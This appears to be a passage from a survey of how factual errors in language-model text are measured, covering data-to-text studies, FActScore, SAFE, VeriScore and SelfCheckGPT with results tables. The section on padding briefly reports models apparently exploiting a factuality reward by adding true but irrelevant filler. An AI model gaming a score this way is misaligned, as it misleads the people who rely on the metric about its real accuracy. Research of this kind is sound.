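The work was slow and costly. A 300-word report required about $30 in fees and half an hour of a researcher's time. Eighteen crowd workers tried the qualifying task, which required finding at least 70% of the known errors, and only three passed and stayed on. They found 418 errors in 21 machine-written reports averaging 289 words, or about seven per 100 words. Thomson and Reiter then ran an extended extractor on the same reports. In this table, recall is the share of the marked errors that the extractor caught, and precision is the share of its flags that matched a marked error.

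| Error type | Example | Errors marked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A 5–2 record for a team that was 5–0 | 184 | 34.3% | 57.1% |
| Name | "Monday" for a game on Wednesday | 105 | 38.8% | 75.5% |
| Word | A "strong" first half for the team that was behind | 80 | None caught | – |
| Context | A player who appears to belong to the other team | 19 | None caught | – |
| Not checkable | A scoring average partway through the season | 6 | None caught | – |
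| Other | – | 3 | None caught | – |
| No majority on the type | – | 21 | – | – |

By these figures the extractor caught roughly 104 of the 418 errors, or a quarter. It cannot report word or context errors, because every value in its records is a name or a number. It also needs the text to state a fact in the same form as the table. The tables give points by quarter, so the extractor missed a false claim that the Toronto Raptors had outscored the Miami Heat 64–52 in the first half. It also missed a claim that a player had scored 37 points over his last two games, when he had scored 33, because the table covered only one of the games.

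Later systems have scored above 90% on relation generation, but the metric misses so many errors that a report can score this high and still be full of them. The most accurate of the three systems in Thomson and Reiter's sample averaged 15 errors per report, although each system had written about different games. They estimate that sports stories would need to average fewer than one error to be publishable.

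### WikiTableT: sections of Wikipedia articles

A box score at least says what each number means. The tables in WikiTableT often say only that a person or place comes up somewhere in the text. For this dataset, Chen, Wiseman and Gimpel (2020), in *WIKITABLET*, paired about 1.5 million sections of Wikipedia articles with three kinds of data:

- The article table combines the infobox with entries from Wikidata, a structured database of facts, and is the same for every section of an article.
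- The title table gives the article's title and the headings above the section.
- The section table lists names, dates and hyperlinks that software found in or matched to the section, each with a type such as "person" or "film character".

The average section in WikiTableT has 116 words and 52 records. Chen and colleagues dropped sections with too few records for their length, so that the models would have enough data to generate the text.

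The tables for a section about the comic-book hero Wolfsbane list Father Craig as a person and include Muir Island and a group called the Reavers. In Wikipedia's text, Wolfsbane learns that Craig was in league with her enemies, but the tables don't include this. In one model's version, Craig recruits mutants to fight the Reavers on Muir Island, dies in the battle and then rescues a mutant. Later in the passage, "Father Craig tells Father Craig" about another death. The model made up the events, but most of the names came from the tables and still raise its PARENT score.

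The same thing happened with LeSean McCoy, an American football player. In one output, he had a leading role in a film that does not exist. In another, the authorities suspended him for "violating the Marvel Cinematic Universe" and cleared him of all charges on Twitter. Chen and colleagues observed that the models seemed to include as many entities from the tables as possible, which would explain why the film franchise appeared in a passage about his suspension.

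The method of choosing words also affected the results. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, here those that together hold 90% of the probability. Beam search keeps several promising versions of the text and continues the best ones, but its output tends to be repetitive. Chen and colleagues therefore tried blocking repeated three-word sequences, which cut their repetition measure from 18.8 to 1.9. PARENT precision was 62.2 for beam search with blocking and 54.2 for nucleus sampling, so the tables supported less of the text produced by nucleus sampling.

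Human judges rated the outputs from 1 to 5.

| Source of the text | Grammar | Coherence | Faithfulness to the article table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Beam search | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Nucleus sampling | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Beam search with blocking | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the machine's text from Wikipedia's, but the individual ratings suggest that the judges missed errors. In one output, the 7th Marquess of Exeter married on 17 January 1934, but his wife was born on 1 September 1935. Its judge gave it 5 for coherence. Another output, in which a basketball player was a senior in 1987–88 and a junior in 1988–89, got 5 for both grammar and coherence. A genuine Wikipedia passage got 3 for each, apparently because it opened with an unexplained "he". Only one person judged each text, and the texts were all under 100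 tokens because the judges had struggled with longer ones in a pilot study. Contradictions between distant sentences would be even easier to overlook in a full article.

### Faults in the table

Problems in the input cause some false statements. In the ToTTo dataset, each example is a Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted, and the model writes a sentence about those cells. In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) traced errors in sentences generated from political tables to their causes. They first examined 754 outputs from each of two versions of Google's T5 model and found factual errors in 17% of the smaller version's outputs and 11% of the larger version's.

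Errors often occurred because a relevant cell was not highlighted. In a table on the 1996 US House elections, the highlighted cells included the 7.54% of the vote won by Eleanor Holmes Norton's opponent but not Norton's own 90%. Llama 2-13B wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and invented a figure of 22.38% for her opponent. In a table on Minnesota Amendment 2, the labels for "No" and "Yes" were not highlighted. T5-base wrote that 53.84% of voters had approved the measure, although that share had rejected it, and reported the 46.16% who voted yes as the turnout.

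Merged cells caused similar trouble. One table listed all of a state's Senate candidates, with their parties and vote shares, in a single cell. T5-base wrote that Dan Sullivan had beaten Mark Begich in Alaska by 45.8% to 3.7%. Sullivan actually had 48.0% and Begich 45.8%, while the 3.7% belonged to a Libertarian. When Sundararajan and colleagues put names, parties and percentages in separate columns and kept only the top two candidates, the model got the result right.

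They made such repairs for 210 faulty examples and tested the Llama 2 models on 40 of the harder ones.

| Model | Examples | Errors before repair | Errors after repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 210 | 134 | 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 210 | 95 | 41 | 57% |
| Llama 2-7B | 40 | 50 | 24 | 52% |
| Llama 2-13B | 40 | 45 | 11 | 76% |

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. T5 had already failed on these examples, so almost any change to the input might have removed some of the errors. Some of the gain also came from omitting content, and all four models left out part of the input more often.

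Repair did little to reduce unsupported additions. Llama 2-7B made five both before and after repair, and the 13B version went from seven to five, although both were prompted to use only the table. Some wrong assumptions also remained. Joseph Haslet ran for governor in 1804 and 1807 and lost both times, but his name was in the table's title, and every model still described him as the winner.

### Newer models

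Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, gave general-purpose models freshly collected data that they could not have seen in training. The models wrote weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts and short descriptions of Wikidata entities. The prompt told them not to add information, but crowd workers still found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the outputs from three open models with 7 billion parameters, and in 61% of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

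The kind of error depended on the input. Entity descriptions, which had the simplest inputs, averaged 0.11 contradictions and 1.01 unverifiable claims each, so the models mostly copied the data correctly but added to it. Weather forecasts, the longest texts, averaged more than eight errors each. The models also guessed missing units, such as the unit for a wind speed.

Kasner and Dušek also had GPT-4 mark errors in the same outputs, and it found more than the crowd workers did. GPT-4 and the workers each marked about 21% of all words as wrong, but they agreed on only 6.3%. Their marks had a correlation of 0.26 for individual words and 0.93 for average error counts by task. The word-level correlation between two human annotators was only slightly higher, at 0.36. A model judge can therefore show which tasks are hard, but a single mark is weak evidence that a word is wrong. In *LLMs as Span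 Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) likewise found only moderate agreement between models and skilled annotators, and the models made errors about as often as skilled crowd workers.

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, repeated the five tasks with newer models and used GPT-5.1 as the main judge. They tested models as released and also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on WebNLG, the hand-written graph-to-text dataset. The trained model then wrote examples for a much smaller model to imitate (distillation). The figures are errors per output.

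| Task | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B trained on WebNLG | Distilled 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity descriptions | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey reports | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Health chart captions | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.76 | 2.53 | 1.86 | 4.47 |

GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.6 errors per output, compared with 2.4 for GPT-3.5 in the earlier study. The two studies used different judges, so the exact ratio means little, but the improvement is large. GPT-4.1 is now old, and current models probably do better. *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a set of lecture slides, also reports better results with newer models, and worse results in languages other than English.

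Training on clean pairs made short, simple texts almost free of errors, but weather forecasts stayed difficult. The distilled model covered more of the data than untrained or WebNLG-trained models of the same size, so it did not get its low error scores by leaving things out. Three human annotators agreed well on contradictions but poorly on unverifiable claims, so the counts of unverifiable claims, the errors closest to invention, are the least reliable.

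*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) found that fine-tuning a diffusion model on ToTTo raised its overall word-overlap scores, but its output became less faithful to the table in some settings.

The best recent evidence on long reports comes from basketball summaries. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B the complete play-by-play logs of 30 NBA games as the original text, as a table with a row for each play, and as JSON, which labels every value and nests related values together. They marked 3,312 errors by hand in the models' 180 summaries.

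| Input format | Llama errors per 100 words | Qwen errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table rows | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

JSON worked best, even though its 70,000 to 80,000 tokens made the input five or six times as long as the original text. Where the original text did not fully identify players, Qwen sometimes made up names. Wording errors, such as calling a layup a free throw or claiming that a team "tied the game" when it had not, were common in every format. At the JSON error rate, a summary of 400 to 500 words still contains roughly ten errors.

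## FActScore and its successors: checking a biography fact by fact

A checker can compare a basketball report with the table of statistics that comes with it, but has to find other evidence for a biography that a chatbot writes from memory. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a biography into atomic facts and calculates the percentage that a trusted source supports. Most later measures for long texts keep this approach but change the evidence, how they split the text or the scoring formula.

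Grading whole sentences would be too coarse, since 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

### How FActScore works

The automatic version has five steps:

1. A researcher prompts the model with "Tell me a bio of" and a name, and sets the answer aside if the model declines.
2. A second language model splits the biography into atomic facts.
3. For each fact, a search program retrieves passages from Wikipedia.
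4. A judge model reads the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
5. A program calculates the share of supported facts in each biography and averages the shares.

score of a biography = supported facts / all facts

FActScore = average score over all the biographies the model agreed to write

Suppose that the Wikipedia article on Tove Aldersund, the invented botanist from earlier, covers her nationality, her work on lichens and her birth in Bergen in 1881, but not her teaching post in Trondheim. A model writes, "Tove Aldersund was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1891. She taught at a school in Trondheim and won a gold medal in 1923 for her study of lichens."

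| Atomic fact | Wikipedia article | World |
|---|---|---|
| She was Norwegian. | Supports it | True |
| She was a botanist. | Supports it | True |
| She was born in Bergen. | Supports it | True |
| She was born in 1891. | Contradicts it | False |
| She taught at a school in Trondheim. | Silent | True |
| She won a gold medal. | Silent | False |
| She won it in 1923. | Silent | False |
| She studied lichens. | Supports it | True |

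The biography scores 4/8, or 50%. The teaching post lowers the score even though it is true, and the invented medal counts twice because its date is a separate fact. Every fact has the same weight, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, so a wrong birth year lowers the score no more than a wrong detail about a school.

### The 2023 scores

For the main study, Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia articles and collected biographies of them from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models, and from Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web. Human annotators corrected the machine's splitting of the biographies into facts and labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

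| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Supported share of the relevant facts | 49% | 65% | 85% |

The last row follows from the published label counts. Irrelevant facts lower the FActScore. They account for about half of Perplexity's shortfall, because the system often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

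Scores fell steeply for people who rarely appear in training text. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. Perplexity searches the web, but its score still fell by half, so searching did not make up for a lack of material about someone.

Some of the unsupported facts were not errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that a third contradicted Wikipedia on a word or number. For instance, Perplexity wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been named Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. For another 23%, the relevant pages did not mention the claim, and in 10% the annotators had made a mistake. Citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of the supported sentences had one and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

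Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues tested automatic judges against the human labels. A judge model needs the Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT rated 82.1% of InstructGPT's facts as true without them, nearly twice the human figure, and 47.6% with them. The paper's abstract reports an error below two percentage points, but no single judge achieved that for all three systems. A small Llama model, combined with a test of how likely each word of a fact is, came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT but missed by 9.9 for Perplexity. ChatGPT with passages came within 0.8 points for Perplexity but missed by 5.1 and 6.8 for the other two. An average can also be accurate because wrong verdicts cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the Llama combination, but its mistakes were mostly in the same direction, so its averages were often worse.

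The automatic judges made it inexpensive to score 12 models and a set of human-written biographies. The human-written biographies scored well above those of every model. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT but wrote 61 facts per biography, compared with 37. Writing more facts does not in itself raise a FActScore, so a model could score 100% by writing one safe sentence about each person.

### SAFE: web evidence and credit for detail

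In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks facts with Google instead of Wikipedia. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), SAFE splits the text much as FActScore does, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, drops the facts it classes as irrelevant, and by default runs five searches for each remaining fact before reaching a verdict. The rewriting is needed because a judge can't check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film it is.

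SAFE also introduced a score that rewards detail. If a text has T facts, of which S are supported, and K is a target number of supported facts, then

precision P = S / T

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

If a web search finds the school records from Trondheim, five of the eight facts about Aldersund are supported, so precision is 0.625. With K set to 10, recall is 0.5 and F1@K is 0.56. A biography that consisted only of "Tove Aldersund was a Norwegian botanist" would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so its F1@K would be 0.33.

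The choice of K can change the result considerably. *HalluLens* (2025) reports early SAFE scores for LongFact, a set of questions that ask for long answers about objects and concepts. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0, but its score fell to 66.4 at K = 178. An answer with 90 supported facts has full recall at K = 64 but only about half at K = 178.

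There is no settled way to choose K. *FactAlign* (2024) used 100. VeriScore, a later measure, uses the median number of claims that all the tested models made on a given task. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also used VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the judge, but set K to the median number of supported claims. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

### VeriScore: only claims that can be checked

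Much of what a chatbot writes is advice, opinion or illustration, and splitting all of it into claims produces statements that are pointless to check. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" among the claims SAFE extracted. SAFE also split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

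VeriScore leaves such material out of the count by extracting only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with any details of its time and place. It reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It then searches Google using the claim as the query and gives a judge model up to ten results. "Tove Aldersund was born in Bergen in 1891" counts as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported.

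Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. However, the setup gave VeriScore an advantage. Annotators were looking for the list with the least uncheckable content. To save money, Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of that content.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, and inconclusive results are usually the reason. When annotators checked 320 claims against their search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3% and were inconclusive for the rest. Many of these remaining claims, such as the claim that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, needed more than a search snippet to check.

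Biographies were harder than other topics. GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, scored 86.7 on LongFact questions but only 56.7 on biographies. Gemma 2B, a very small model from Google, scored 60.7 and 4.6. Song and colleagues also attributed a large gap between two versions of GPT-3.5 to answer length. The version that wrote about nine sentences per answer averaged 43.5 across six tasks, while the one that wrote about 16 averaged 56.0.

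### BAFE: Wikipedia first, then the web

Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) to make large experiments on text length practical. It first compares each atomic fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the fact, the program rewrites the fact to make sense alone and runs a single Google search. Of the eight facts about Aldersund, four would pass at the first stage and four would need one search each, whereas SAFE would run up to 40 searches for all eight.

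Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 facts from machine-written biographies by majority vote. Zhao and colleagues then ran all three programs on the same facts.

| Program | Agreement with people | Facts judged as people did | Cost per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | 550 | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | 664 | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | 702 | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

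FActScore's agreement with the annotators is low partly because it measures whether Wikipedia supports a fact, while the annotators judged whether the fact was true. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the correct claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the claim because it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

The gap between SAFE and BAFE is harder to explain this way, because both search the web. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a full Wikipedia page gives more context than search snippets, and that SAFE's repeated searches mostly return duplicates and noise. Their test covered only biographies of people who have Wikipedia articles, which suits BAFE because it looks there first.

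### True facts about the wrong person

All of these programs check each fact separately, so they can miss errors that come from combining facts. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a paragraph Llama 2 wrote about Dick Hanley, which combines the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of an American football figure of the same name (1970). The paragraph describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

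Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, then finds the one Wikipedia article that best fits each group.

D-FActScore = facts supported by the article chosen for their group / all facts

Suppose a paragraph reads as the life of one man, but six of its ten facts come from an article about a swimmer and four from an article about another man with the same name. The paragraph scores 10/10 on FActScore and 6/10 on D-FActScore.

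To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 people per name. For each name, they gave each model five retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography. Annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People who seem to be described | People actually described |
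|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The new measure reversed the ranking of the two open models, Llama 2 and Tulu 2. Llama 2 copied its passages more faithfully than Tulu 2 but merged more people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate short biography for each person.

Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names and supplied passages about several people, so the gaps would be smaller for an ordinary list of subjects. The automatic version of D-FActScore also missed some of the merging. It scored Llama 2 at 86.4%, while people scored it at 78.4%. The idea would be hard to apply to web evidence because someone would first have to work out which pages are about which namesake. Chiang and Lee also point out that their measure does not catch false links between true facts. For example, it would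 count as correct the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest peak.

### How finely to split

Splitting text into atomic facts can also remove the details that make a claim true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of France's population, which is 64.5 million as of 2026 without the overseas departments. The atomic fact "France has a population of 64.5 million" is wrong for other years or with those departments included. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim count as wrong. TriQua attaches the date and the exclusion to a core statement, then checks all three together but scores each separately, so a wrong year makes only one of the three parts count as wrong.

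On 157 ChatGPT biographies from the 2023 study, TriQua's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.893 and VeriScore's at 0.878. The average error was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua and 9.0 for VeriScore. The difference is small, and part of it may come from the human scores, which count atomic facts and so favor a method that counts small parts. The choice between these two ways of splitting seems to matter little for scoring whole biographies.

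How finely a text is split matters more when each whole sentence gets a single verdict. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, classed a sentence as supported only if all of its claims were. On sentences from ChatGPT biographies, FActScore's splitting prompt produced 11.1 claims per sentence and scored 73.7 on macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported sentences. VeriScore's prompt produced 2.9 claims per sentence and scored 82.8. At least part of the gap arises because each extra claim is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a true sentence split into 11 claims passes only 57% of the time, compared with 86% for one split into three. Splitting too little also lowered scores. Over all the test sets, a method that produced fewer than two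 claims per text did about as badly as FActScore's prompt, which produced 23. Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split at a level that suited the judge. It averaged eight claims per text and scored 71.8 overall, two points above VeriScore's prompt.

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) choose whether to split each sentence based on its structure. Their program maps how the sentence connects people, places and other entities. If the map is compact and all in one piece, the judge reads the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks each connection separately and searches again only on those it could not settle.

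### Splitting the answer or reading it whole

Some researchers have questioned whether a judge needs to split the text. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared judges that listed an answer's claims one by one with judges that read the whole answer against a short checklist. Both kinds received a correct reference answer.

The result depended on what counted as a good answer. In ASQA, a set of questions that each have several correct answers, half of the test answers contained only the first half of the reference's content. Zhang labeled these only partially supported, even though everything in them could be true. All four judge models scored 7 to 16 points higher when they read the answer whole than when they split it into claims. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 split the answers, it recognized only 16% of the incomplete ones, because a list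 of the claims in an answer does not show what is missing from it. Splitting the reference and looking for each piece in the answer worked much better, raising accuracy from 85.0% to 97.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the answer worked at least as well as reading it whole. Zhang also relabeled 60 of the ASQA answers by hand with a looser standard of completeness, and on those, splitting did better for every judge. The test used short answers and supplied the correct one, so it provides little evidence about which method finds more errors in a biography. But it suggests that a checker who also cares about omissions should split the Wikipedia article as well as the biography.

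### Padding and the limits of factuality training

A model could also raise its score by adding easy facts. Suppose 10 of a biography's 20 claims are supported. Precision and F1@20 are both 50%. If the model adds ten statements such as "Bergen is a city in Norway", precision rises to 67% and F1@20 to 80%. Padding raises F1@20 more because that metric also rewards detail. The annotators of 2023 would have marked these statements as irrelevant, but an automatic judge that answers only "true" or "false" accepts them.

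Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, looked for such filler in biographies written by models with 8 billion parameters. For each method that produced full-length answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained at least one claim that was true but off the subject. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, because a human audit found that only 55% of the removed claims were irrelevant.

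Filler matters more if developers train a model to maximize the score. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods of training models to be more factual. One of them, FactGRPO, rewards the model mainly for

supported claims / (1 + all claims)

At a fixed precision, this reward rises slightly with length. If half the claims are supported, the reward is 0.45 for a text of 10 claims and 0.48 for a text of 30. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, and Amatya and colleagues conclude that models exploit this, though their own figures are less clear. On biographies, the filter lowered the FactGRPO model's score by 4 points and the untrained model's by 7, while on general questions it lowered them by 15 and 13.

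Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods. To compare the methods fairly, they then trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each one and scored 490 biographies with VeriScore.

| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision without irrelevant claims | Recall (K = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
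| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 47.2% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 43.6% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 46.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 44.0% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 46.6% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 1.9% |

FAITH has the highest precision because its training taught the model to give very short answers, often a single word. Apart from that, the only significant gain was FactGRPO's F1@20 after filtering, which was 0.017 above the untrained model's. The study used one small model, trained each method once and had smaller budgets than the original papers, so it does not show that factuality training can't work. The FactGRPO run in the original setup had only a tenth of the published number of steps.

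The choice of evidence changed the scores more than any training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. In *FactAlign*, replacing Google with a Wikipedia search gave counts of supported and unsupported facts that correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. These correlations don't establish that the source hardly matters, because a correlation stays high even if all the scores drop together, and a Wikipedia search can reach more than one article.

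Other parts of the measurement were unstable too. Two runs of VeriScore on the same text extracted identical claims less than half the time. Adding or removing models from the comparison changed the median claim count, and therefore K, enough to move F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same text. In an audit of 300 claims, the two annotators agreed on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the precision figures in the table are probably too low.

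### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests with the biography prompts from FActScore and the questions from LongFact. OpenAI's o3 model listed the relevant factual claims in each answer, then looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI charted the error rates in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* for answers written without web access and in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* for answers written with it. Its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use.

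| Share of claims with an error | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, no web access | 3.7% | 24.2% |
| Biographies, web access | 1.0% | Over 5% |
| ChatGPT prompts, web access | 4.5% | 12.7% |

OpenAI has released stronger models since, so current error rates may well be lower. The 2025 figures are already far better than the 58.3% precision ChatGPT achieved in 2023, although differences between the two tests favor the newer model. In 2023, a fact counted against ChatGPT if it was irrelevant or if Wikipedia did not mention it, while OpenAI's grader could search the whole web and listed only relevant claims. OpenAI also compared its grader with people on the ChatGPT prompts, and the two agreed on whether claims were correct 75% of the time. When OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed.

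Even at these rates, many biographies would contain a mistake. If each has 35 facts and errors are independent, about 73% would contain at least one mistake at an error rate of 3.7%, and about 30% at 1.0%.

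## SelfCheckGPT: finding inventions by comparing repeated samples

FActScore and its successors need a source that covers the subject, and for an obscure person there may be none. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) looks for errors without an outside source by having a model answer the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well, while a detail it invents may change from one sample to the next, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

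The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on chatbots whose owners don't reveal the probabilities behind each word.

### Five ways to compare samples

SelfCheckGPT has five versions. Each scores every sentence in a passage, and a higher score means the sentence agrees less with the samples.

- The BERTScore version measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. It finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1.
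- The question-answering version generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A separate model answers them from the original passage and then from each sample, and the score rises with the number of mismatches.
- The n-gram version counts how often words or short word sequences occur in the passage and the samples. In its best form, it scores a sentence by its single rarest word.
- The entailment version uses a classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. The score is the average probability of a contradiction, leaving out the option that the texts are unrelated.
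- The prompting version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average.

Suppose a model writes this about Tove Aldersund, the invented botanist from Bergen: "Tove Aldersund was a botanist. She was born in Stavanger." Five more samples all call her a botanist, but their second sentences differ.

| Sample | Second sentence | Supports "botanist" | Supports "born in Stavanger" |
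|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was born in Oslo. | Yes | No |
| 2 | She was born in Bergen. | Yes | No |
| 3 | She was born in Stavanger. | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | She was born in Trondheim. | Yes | No |
| 5 | She studied mosses in Iceland. | Yes | No |

The prompting version scores the first sentence 0/5 = 0 and the second 4/5 = 0.8. Sample 5 counts against the birthplace even though it doesn't mention one. The n-gram version uses word counts and also scores the second sentence higher. The six texts contain 60 words, including "botanist" six times and "Stavanger" twice. The rarest words in the first sentence score −ln(6/60) = 2.3, and "Stavanger" scores −ln(2/60) = 3.4.

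If the original passage had correctly given Bergen, that sentence would also have scored 0.8, because only one sample agrees with it. A high score shows that the model's output is uncertain, but the sentence may still be true.

### Results on GPT-3 passages

Manakul and colleagues built their test set from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies with infoboxes. To avoid very obscure people, they randomly picked 238 subjects from the longest 20% of the test entries. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject, averaging 185 tokens, and annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences.

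| Label | Meaning | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Everything is correct | 516 | 27.0% |
| Minor inaccurate | Partly false, but related to the subject | 631 | 33.1% |
| Major inaccurate | Entirely invented | 761 | 39.9% |

Two people labeled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained an error was 0.75, corrected for chance. When the two labelers disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label.

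For each subject, GPT-3 wrote one main passage at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1. The obvious alternative to comparing these passages was to use GPT-3's own token probabilities, since uncertainty about a fact should lower the probability of the words stating it. Manakul and colleagues also tried probabilities from another model, LLaMA-30B, as a substitute for when the writing model's probabilities are unavailable.

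The first two columns below give the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how well a method finds one type of sentence across all thresholds. Random guessing scores 73.0 for sentences with errors and 27.0 for accurate ones, the same as each type's percentage of the sentences. The last column gives the correlation between the method's scores and human scores for whole passages, multiplied by 100.

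| Method | Sentences with errors | Accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3, least likely token | 87.5 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-30B, highest token entropy | 80.9 | 37.9 | 35.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
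| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

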